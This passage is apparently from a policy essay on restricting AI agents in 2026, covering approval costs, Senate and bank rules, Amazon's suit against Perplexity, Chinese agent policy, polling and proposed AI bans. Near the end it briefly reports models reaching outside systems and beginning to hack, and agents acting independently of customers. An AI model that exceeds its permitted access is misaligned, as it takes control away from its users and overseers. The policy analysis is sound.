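| A person, without AI | 5 minutes | 5,000 | £100,000 |
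| A person, after AI drafts the payment | 1 minute | 1,000 | £20,000 |
| An agent, without approval | None | 0 | £0 |

The tool provides 80% of the possible saving. Refusing the agent costs the firm the other £20,000, which is 1% of its profit if its annual profit is £2 million. If the average invoice is £1,000, approval pays for itself when the bookkeeper stops 20 wrong payments a year that the agent would have made, or one in every 3,000 payments.

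The result depends heavily on how long an approval takes. If each approval takes three minutes, refusing agents costs £60,000 and the tool provides less than half of the saving. If each takes ten seconds, refusal costs about £3,300, but the bookkeeper is probably no longer reading what they approve.

The productivity lost by limiting agents also depends on what needs approval. Suppose a software team gives its agents 20 tasks a day and each task takes 200 commands. Approving all 4,000 commands, at 15 seconds each, would occupy two people full time. Reviewing only the finished work, at ten minutes a task, would take less than three and a half hours. A rule that let agents work freely on an isolated copy, but required approval before anything left it, would take much less staff time than one that required approval for every step. It would also allow much of what makes agents useful, so some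 supporters of refusal would regard it as a defeat.

### Who could refuse for longest

Refusing agents is easiest to bear where each decision is valuable and human approval is a small part of the cost. If a solicitor charges £1,500 to handle a house sale and spends 15 minutes checking the final documents, at £100 an hour, the check costs £25, or less than 2% of the fee. Doctors who prescribe drugs, banks that make large transfers and engineers who run chemical plants are in a similar position. Their mistakes are expensive or impossible to undo, and most of their competitors need the same licences, so a regulator can hold them all to the same limit.

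Government offices could also refuse agents for a long time, because they don't lose customers to faster rivals. Their weak point is the budget, as at the Department of Agriculture. A legislature that wanted people to approve decisions about benefits or permits would have to fund those jobs every year.

Ordinary accounting is somewhere in the middle. A builder can spare a minute to approve each invoice, but invoices are most of the work at an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, so a foreign rival that doesn't require approvals could charge much less. Customer service has the same problem, since wages are most of its cost. Alibaba's low ratings suggest that some companies could attract customers by having human staff answer them, at least until agents become more pleasant to deal with.

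Software companies would probably stop refusing agents early. Their work is easy to test and to sell across borders, and they compete with companies in countries such as China, whose government wants agents to spread quickly. Some of their best programmers already refuse to work without AI. Refusal would end soonest in work where a person can't respond in time, such as high-speed share trading or stopping a cyberattack in progress. Waiting even ten seconds for approval there could cost more than the transaction is worth.

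## Restrictions on AI agents in force in 2026

In 2026 the United States Senate, several large American banks and parts of the Chinese state restricted AI agents while allowing AI tools or more limited software. Most were trying to protect their own files, money or customers, and few objected to the use of agents elsewhere.

### The Senate's three chatbots

In March 2026 the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computer systems, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official work, according to FedScoop. Copilot was already built into the Senate's Microsoft software, and each employee could also have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

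The Senate still forbids AI agents. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) attributes this to a Senate policy against any platform that can independently access internal drives, email, Teams chats or other Senate resources. The policy excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Because the restriction depends on what the software can access, a model that is allowed in a chat window can still be forbidden when it runs inside an agent.

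The rule forbids an AI assistant from retrieving data by itself, even if it only reads the data. An assistant that opened a senator's mailbox to summarise it would break the rule. An aide who wants a summary has to give the chatbot the message. That takes longer, but a person chooses what the model sees. This also gives some protection against prompt injection, which matters in an office that anyone can email.

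Congressional staff can do a lot with permitted tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes lawmakers and aides using AI to write speeches and news releases, sort letters from constituents, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The Senate therefore still has a good substitute for agents, as was commonly the case with limits that lasted. But as the title's mention of "little oversight" suggests, a ban on agents doesn't guarantee careful use of tools. An aide can paste an amendment into a bill by hand, and it can still become law without anyone reading it properly.

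One complaint about the rule is that senators can't use what they are trying to regulate. McDaniel (2026) points out in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices are not authorised to use the advanced tools at the centre of the AI safety debate. Somebody who has only used a chatbot may not realise how much an agent can do in ten minutes, or how quickly a person tires of approving its requests. But senators also regulate nuclear power stations without operating them. They could try agents on an isolated computer that held no Senate documents, which would answer most of the complaint without exposing anybody's email.

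The House of Representatives has its own list of approved products, which differs from the Senate's. Two aides working on the same bill in different chambers may therefore have different software.

The Senate's restriction looks more like a pause than a lasting refusal. The March notice allowed more than earlier policies had, and officials could add an agent to the list in the same way, without a Senate vote. The office has no commercial rivals, so pressure to allow agents is more likely to come from workload, as at the Department of Agriculture. An office that receives more letters each year with the same staff will want software that opens them.

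It is unclear how many aides evade the rule. The Senate can control what aides install on its computers, but an aide could run an agent on a personal laptop, using only public documents, and bring the result to work. This would undermine the rule's purpose much less than giving the agent a Senate password, because the agent would have no access to the aide's mailbox.

### Customers who share their bank login

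Banks have a harder problem because the people using agents are their customers. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, says that major American banks have detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. The customer has usually given the agent permission and a login, but the bank never agreed to this. Most banks require customers to log in themselves.

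Sources told Mills that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. Some agents had phoned banks' call centres or seemed to act independently of customers' requests.

Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the sources, because an outside agent may simply be following a customer's instructions, and a bank can block agents before any of them misbehaves. But the denial is a reason not to treat the block as evidence that agents were already stealing from Morgan Stanley's customers. The sources gave Mills no figures for incidents or money lost.

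The banks' main difficulty is knowing who is acting. Many can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, and one executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart. The bank sees a correct login whether a payment from the bookkeeper's account comes from the bookkeeper, an agent following her instructions, an agent that has misunderstood them, or a thief's agent using a stolen password.

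Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. Customers already use it for budgeting programs such as Quicken, which collect information from several accounts but cannot spend money. An agent with read-only access could identify that the timber merchant's bill was due, check that the firm had enough money and draft the payment, but the bookkeeper would have to send it. Supporters of refusal want almost exactly this division between tools and agents, and banks are adopting it for security reasons.

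Read-only access does not help if the customer gives the agent her full login instead. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, but many evidently do. This evasion began before much of the enforcement, since banks were rewriting their terms of service in response to agents that already had access to accounts. Banks could still stop such an agent from making payments by requiring a security key for each one.

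Banks also have reason to be cautious because of liability. American rules generally protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but not against transfers by someone they gave their login to, unless they had told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. How this applies to software is unsettled. If a customer's agent sent $20,000 to a fraudster, the customer would probably demand the money from the bank anyway, and the bank might refund it rather than argue about the law in public.

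### What would bring the agents back

The executives who spoke to Mills don't expect to refuse agents for ever. Several recognised that customers would want to use them and that banks would need a middle ground, but thought being too permissive was too risky for now.

Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, is more specific about when the restrictions could end. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), he supports limiting or removing agents' access as long as they lack verifiable digital credentials. The Alliance is working on a system that would let people hold digital versions of documents such as passports. An agent could then show that an identifiable person had authorised it to take certain actions within set limits, and an auditor could check this afterwards. Shikiar has an interest in promoting such standards, but they address the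 banks' stated problem.

The pause could still be long. The European Union requires its members to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 and banks to accept it by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every country will be on time. A few US states, including California and Georgia, issue driving licences that people can keep on their phones, but Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with them.

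With a working credential, the bank could verify that the building firm had authorised its agent to pay invoices. But the agent could still be tricked into paying a false invoice, and the credential would not protect the bookkeeper's job. If banks then lifted their restrictions, they would have solved their own problem but left two of the main objections to agents unresolved.

Banks can also restrict the agents they run themselves, and some tightened their controls in November. A bank has much more power over these agents because it chooses the software and can read every log. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, told Daly that auditors should test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones, as well as the individual steps. He also said companies should reassess their controls when they change the model, connect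 new software or give an agent a broader mandate. Like the certificates Feng and colleagues proposed, this is a way to manage agents rather than refuse them.

Competition could end the restrictions on customers' agents before the security problem is solved. Suppose 50,000 of a bank's customers want to use agents. If the bank allows them, one in a thousand of these customers loses $20,000 each year, and refunding them costs the bank $1 million. If it refuses, a tenth of them move to another bank, and losing the $150 profit on each costs it $750,000, so it refuses. Later, twice as many customers want agents, and each is half as likely to lose money through an agent's mistake. Allowing agents still costs $1 million, but refusing them now costs $1.5 million, so the bank allows them.

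How many customers leave their bank depends on whether they have a better alternative. As long as the largest banks all restrict agents, an annoyed customer gains little by moving from one to another. A smaller bank that advertised that it allows agents would give such customers a reason to switch.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Online shops face the same problem as banks, and one of their disputes has reached an appeal court. Perplexity, the company behind the study of search engines and agents, also makes the web browser Comet. Comet's optional Assistant can shop for the user on sites such as Amazon. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

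Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its online store, but Comet's assistant entered anyway. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded in a letter (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*) that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued Perplexity the following month.

Much of the dispute concerns the user-agent string, a short description of itself that a browser normally sends to websites. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal that an AI agent was active. With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

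Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district judge described the case as a close call, but in March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Appeal judges put her order on hold, then cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal court's decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers directed an agent that acted autonomously. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at the checkout without making Apple the shopper. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with its help.

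The court treated the Assistant, a shopping agent, as its user's tool, although people who want to keep AI tools but refuse agents would want to refuse it. These positions are compatible because the court was deciding who is responsible under a law against hacking, and software can't be a defendant. But a legislature that wanted to restrict agents could not rely on older laws to distinguish them from tools, so it would have to write its own definition.

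Smith also worried that if the Assistant's visits were hacking, people who sent it to buy something might be guilty of helping. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery, and that it created security risks. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not reproduce all of those risks, and only one of his examples involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

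The decision is limited to a temporary order, the meaning of "access" and the facts in the record. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, or might be liable if it controlled the Assistant differently. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

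Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

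Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, that it seemed to store customers' login details and that Meta had never announced that Muse would visit the store. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined.

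Amazon refuses other companies' shopping agents, including Meta's Muse, but introduced agentic products of its own in 2025. It complained to Business Insider that outside agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider struggle over who controls the relationship with the customer. A person who sends an agent to buy a kettle, for example, doesn't see the advertisements along the way. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant, which can decide whether a delivery app may take orders for it. By that reasoning, Amazon could accept Muse once Meta offered acceptable terms.

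Amazon seems more likely than banks to keep restricting agents, because its reasons are commercial. Better credentials could ease banks' security concerns but would not bring shoppers back to Amazon's recommendations. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. But a rival shop that accepted all of them would gain customers who like using agents, and Amazon would have to decide how many customers it was willing to lose.

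The case affects anyone who tries to restrict agents at the account level. If the user counts as the one entering the account, a shop's most reliable legal option is to enforce its contract with the user, which means threatening its own customers. Blocking is less unpleasant, but the shop has to recognise the agent. Amazon was able to recognise Muse, a prominent product from a large company. An agent built by one programmer for personal use would be much harder to notice, though it would also matter less to Amazon.

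### OpenClaw in Chinese offices

In March 2026, China restricted the AI agent OpenClaw in state offices, with notices warning staff at government bodies and state-owned companies, including banks, against installing it on office computers. OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into an agent on the user's computer, where it can open files, send messages and operate other software. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. At about the same time as the warnings, local governments in technology centres such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to businesses that built products with it.

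The two policies are more consistent than they seem. An official's computer may hold tax records or state secrets, while a start-up's holds mostly its own work. A government that wants the industry to grow has reason to let start-ups take the risk first. It can then watch what goes wrong, as the Amish do when the rest of society adopts a technology before them.

The notices are weak evidence of willingness to refuse agents. They concerned one program, and Chinese companies make others. A bank that removed OpenClaw from its computers could replace it with an agent from a supplier its regulator trusted. The stated concern was security, which again suggests that the restrictions are a pause until somebody offers a safer version.

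Anyone can copy OpenClaw, so enforcing the limit depends on employers, who can search their own computers and discipline whoever installed it. As in the Senate, this does not reach personal devices. An official could photograph a document and give it to an agent at home, which would be worse for security than using a supervised agent in the office. A strict rule with no approved alternative may encourage officials to do this.

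### Three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, its economic planning agency and its industry ministry published the Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them. They define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, and the sixth item calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

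1. decisions reserved for the user
2. decisions that an agent may carry out once the user has authorised it
3. decisions that an agent may make autonomously.

In the building firm, only the bookkeeper might be allowed to change the timber merchant's account number, while the agent might need her authorisation to pay the merchant but be free to file the receipt on its own. The Opinions leave this sorting of particular decisions for later, and their effect depends almost entirely on it. If a single authorisation in January could cover every payment until December, the second category, decisions that need authorisation, would include those of the assistant that pays by itself.

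Users are also supposed to keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to have the final say over them. These rights are useful when an action is easy to reverse. A bookkeeper can move a misfiled receipt, but she is unlikely to recover money sent to a fraudster if she only rejects the transfer the next morning.

Commentators disagree about whether the Opinions bind anyone. The document's wording and form suggest that it mostly guides officials and doesn't create duties that a company could be punished for breaking. In the Chinese system, opinions of this kind are policy documents, which rank below laws and ministries' formal regulations. The items on security and governance list things to study, explore and improve, and set no fines. The item on decisions calls for boundaries to be defined but doesn't define them, so a company can't yet violate them.

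That could change by sector. The eleventh item sets out tiers of governance. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may be used and to apply measures such as compulsory filing, testing and product recalls, in line with existing laws and standards. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessment, online platforms' rules and industry self-regulation. They also support mandatory standards in health care, transport, the media and public security. The health regulator may therefore impose binding limits on a hospital's use of agents well before the building firm faces any.

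The Opinions are meant to spread agents as well as control them. They implement the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for over 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The target combines agents with devices, so China could meet it without 70% of people or firms using agents. Still, a local official who has to report rising adoption has little reason to move decisions from the autonomous category to the reserved one.

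Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as deploying first and governing along the way. It reports that many Chinese experts think Americans who fear runaway agents assume the agents will have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, and shut it down. These controls, which include the banks' read-only access, are sensible, but they apply to agents that a society has already decided to allow. China is relevant to refusal mainly because countries that refused agents would have to compete with it.

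Some of China's plans could also make refusal easier to enforce. The Opinions propose exploring platforms where developers would register each agent with a digital identity and a statement of what it can do. The platforms are meant to help agents find, trust and pay one another, but a bank could also use the register to admit approved agents or block all registered ones.

### Pauses, so far

| Restriction | Time since it began, in early December 2026 | Who could end it | What would make that easier |
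|---|---|---|---|
| Senate limit to three chat products | Nearly nine months | Senate officials | An agent that can't leak documents |
| Chinese notices against OpenClaw | Nearly nine months | Government bodies and regulators | An approved domestic agent |
| Amazon's block on Muse | Eleven weeks | Amazon | An agreement with Meta |
| Morgan Stanley's block on outside agents | At least six weeks | The bank | Proof of who authorised an agent |

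A few officials or managers could end any of these restrictions without asking the public. None has the kind of procedural protection that Austria gave its refusal of nuclear power. The restrictions have so far imposed little burden beyond some staff time and some irritated customers.

Such short periods are weak evidence of whether a restriction is a pause or a lasting refusal. Suppose restrictions like these last either two years on average or ten, with a constant chance of ending each month. A restriction would have a 78% chance of lasting six months if the average is two years, and a 95% chance if it is ten. Someone who initially thought the two averages equally likely should put the probability of the ten-year average at 55% after seeing one restriction last six months, and at 69% after seeing four independent restrictions do so.

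These restrictions aren't independent, however. Three of the four respond largely to the same security problems, so a good solution could end all three within a few months of one another, and a large theft by an agent could prolong them. But agents improved a great deal during 2026, so the temptation to use them grew faster than in most historical cases. That makes nine months of refusal stronger evidence that societies can refuse agents than it would be if the technology had not improved.

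Low reported evasion would be weak evidence of compliance, because the organisations with the most to fear from agents have said they can't reliably detect them. If a bank reports few agents in its accounts, its customers may be following the rules, or it may be failing to detect the agents they use. It would be more informative to compare the number of agents the bank catches with the number customers admit to using in an anonymous survey.

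The best test of whether banks object to agents themselves, or only to the security risk, will come when banks can verify an agent's identity and mandate. Any bank that still requires a person to send every payment will then have begun to refuse agents for reasons other than security.

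## Opinion surveys and proposed laws

A bank that could verify AI agents but still refused them would need support from its customers, and a law against agents would need support from voters. Americans say they want limits on AI in general, but few surveys have separate questions about AI that writes drafts and AI that acts without approval. People's answers depend heavily on which kind they have in mind.

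### What people tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday activities. These answers are compatible because "assist" suggests a tool, and someone who likes help with letters may still object to software that sends them.

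A survey for Workday, which sells office software and AI agents, shows how much a question's wording affects the answers. In May and June 2025, Hanover Research asked 2,950 managers and software specialists on several continents how comfortable they were with agents in different roles. Three quarters were comfortable working alongside an agent, but only 30% were comfortable being managed by one, and 24% were comfortable with agents operating in the background without people knowing. The last question mixes autonomy with secrecy, so many respondents might still accept an agent that pays invoices alone if it sent them a list afterwards.

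For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University instead asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about particular tasks from their own jobs. For 46% of the 844 tasks, workers leaned towards letting AI do the entire task. They also chose among five levels of human involvement, and in 47 occupations the most common choice was the middle one, an equal partnership. Attitudes to autonomy seem to vary with the task, which is a reason to limit particular uses, such as payments or prescriptions, rather than impose a general ban.

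Programmers can already choose between tools and agents. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received about 49,000 responses from 177 countries to its mid-2025 survey. Asked about agents at work, 31% of respondents said they used them, 17% planned to, and 38% had no plans to. The other 14% used AI without agents, only to suggest or complete code. Some of them may have been waiting for better agents, which arrived within a year.

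Companies also use agents despite worrying about them. In a 2025 survey of 353 technology professionals, 96% considered agents a growing risk, and 98% worked for organisations that planned to use more of them. SailPoint, which commissioned the survey, profits from this worry because it sells software for controlling access to accounts. Still, the gap between opinion and use resembles the one between what Haredi women thought of the internet and how many used it.

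People who use agents may still sincerely object to them. A manager caught in a prisoner's dilemma with her competitors could truthfully tell a pollster that she dislikes agents, still deploy them, and vote to ban them. To learn whether she would support a law, a pollster would have to ask whether she wants a limit that also binds her competitors, and what she would give up for it.

Pollsters have asked about such trade-offs mainly for AI in general. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American technological strength. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Slower development sounds painless, and support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned lower wages or a Chinese lead.

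In another survey that autumn, 64% of 2,000 American adults thought that superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be developed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, paid for the survey. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions and people who never would, and it is weak evidence of what either group thinks of software that pays invoices.

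### Aguirre's cap on computing

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes refusing AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Systems with only one or two of these properties could stay, with stricter rules for those that have two. For example, a chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre calls the systems he would keep tools, although some of them act without approval. He would allow the assistant that pays invoices because it is autonomous but not general, so the bookkeeper would still lose that work.

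Aguirre proposes to control AI by limiting computing power. The proposal would cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model at 10²⁷, and would separately cap the speed at which a system may run. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the training cap. A company that wanted to finish much sooner would need far more chips, and inspectors can find a data centre of that size much more easily than a scaffold on a laptop. Very few firms make such chips, and Aguirre wants them to build in controls that let the chips work only under a licence.

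He would also make a developer whose system combined all three properties liable for the harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful, and executives could be personally liable. Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the harm. However, no court would award damages to a bookkeeper who lost work because an agent did the job well.

A fixed cap on computing also allows more capable models as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 32 times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would face Schelling's problem with points on a scale again.

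Aguirre hopes the United States and China will each adopt such limits for their own safety and then agree to check on each other. Control over chips would pressure other countries.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

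The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed within weeks. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill itself covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

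The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap and would take the same 10,000 chips about a month. The original GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, according to outside estimates. The threshold applies whether a developer intends a model for drafting letters or for running agents.

A broader part of the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to deceive people, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,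 Sanders* (2026).

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the bill would not reliably spare tools, because it separates systems by what they are able to do, while a refusal of agents depends on what people permit them to do. A chatbot that only answers questions can deceive its user or write code that speeds up AI research, so it could have a forbidden characteristic without access to any account. A smaller model with none of these characteristics could be given a bank login and left to pay invoices.

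In an announcement quoted by Reason, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which suggests that the ban would cover models already in use. The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. A prosecutor and a company would disagree about whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating.

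After the pause, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who wanted weak rules.

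Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and, in a personal capacity, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Peer pressure of this kind helped sustain several older limits, but a few endorsements do not establish a professional norm.

The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said that in the next Congress he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill would refuse one use of agents, AI research, and could leave office tools alone. According to Reason, the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

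Sanders had already introduced a blunter measure in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The limit would be easy to enforce because building sites are hard to hide, but it would also make computing scarcer for tools and agents alike.

### A test before release, and a treaty

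The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to requiring a licence. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and a developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the tests would have to cover systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control. The Senate has not debated the bill on the floor. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a similar programme within a much broader bill.

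This proposal calls for measuring the danger of long autonomous operation but does not forbid it. The tests apply to the developer's system, which a customer may later connect to anything. The certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed would suit agents better, because they cover what an agent is connected to. The daily penalty has the same weakness as the dockworkers' fine. If a company earned $2 million a day from an untested model, it could pay the minimum penalty of $1 million a day and keep the other half.

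The most detailed treaty proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and place smaller projects under supervision. Countries would move large groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research would allow more capable systems to be trained under the same cap. The United States and China would lead, and members would keep chips from countries that did not join.

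The treaty would limit training and research, so existing chatbots and the agents built on them could keep running. It would prevent anyone from developing a much more capable agent, but existing agents could still log in to people's bank accounts.

Such a treaty has little chance while the American president opposes it. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. Sanders urged him to work with Xi Jinping on limits, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Campaigners are also seeking national bans. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries. One British supporter of a ban said that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".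 Countries adopted similar limits on editing embryos without a worldwide treaty, but a clinic that produced an edited child would have gained far less than a country that secretly trained the strongest AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. They should also ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

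The accord creates no legal duties and does not ban any kind of AI, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent on the day of the signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

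The companies may not police themselves strictly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. Basu also recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking. Still, outside auditors could notice things that nobody else can see. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law.

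| | Refuses | Keeps | Control point | Gatekeeper | Penalty | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems high in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems with one or two of these | Chips and data centres | Regulators | Strict and personal liability | Agreement with China, control of chips |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; pauses advanced AI | Less capable AI | Developers of large models | New department | Up to 20 years in prison | Seek agreements |
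| Hawley and Blumenthal | Advanced AI released without testing | Systems that take part in tests | Release of a model | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | No treaty required |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Existing models | Chips and data centres | International inspectors | Sanctions by members | No chips for outsiders |
| White House accord | Nothing | All AI | Six companies | The companies and their auditors | Loss of reputation | Outside its scope |

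The first four proposals share some features with limits that have lasted. Large data centres give regulators a point of control, and government departments do not profit from selling models. But only inspectors can see whether someone has crossed a line based on computing, and a line based on a capacity for deception is hard for anybody to see. Anyone who broke these limits while others kept them would also gain a great deal. American companies already rely on models that the Sanders and Casar bill might forbid, so the bill resembles Belgium's failed nuclear phase-out more than Austria's decision never to switch its reactor on.

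### Objections and replies

A pause would harm some people who had no part in the argument. If a paused model would have brought forward by six months a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, 5,000 people would die because of the pause. Supporters can answer that the pause is still justified if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by as little as one in 1.6 million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure the probability. This answer also doesn't help people who want to stop office agents to protect jobs, because those agents don't threaten everybody's life. Those people would have to show that tools can deliver most of the same benefits.

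Many critics object mainly to one country acting alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an agency to oversee AI and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Trump says that whoever wins the AI race wins. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, but replies that no other industry sets its own limits according to its appetite for risk.

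Casar's answer is a good argument for regulation, but it does not deal with China. The race models provide a better answer, at least for superintelligence, because a country loses little by staying out of a race that would probably end in disaster. That reasoning fails for ordinary agents, because a country that let software handle its accounts and customer service would endanger nobody abroad and could sell those services more cheaply.

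Charters and licences could also concentrate AI in fewer companies. Suppose a charter costs $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on the charter, and one with $100 million spends half. The large company might support the licence because it keeps competitors out, and the department would depend on a few firms for its information. Supporters can reply that a high threshold spares small firms, since training the largest models already costs more than they can afford. That defence works for the training limits but not for a licence that every agent needs, which might lead a small accounting firm to give up its own agent and rent one from a large company.

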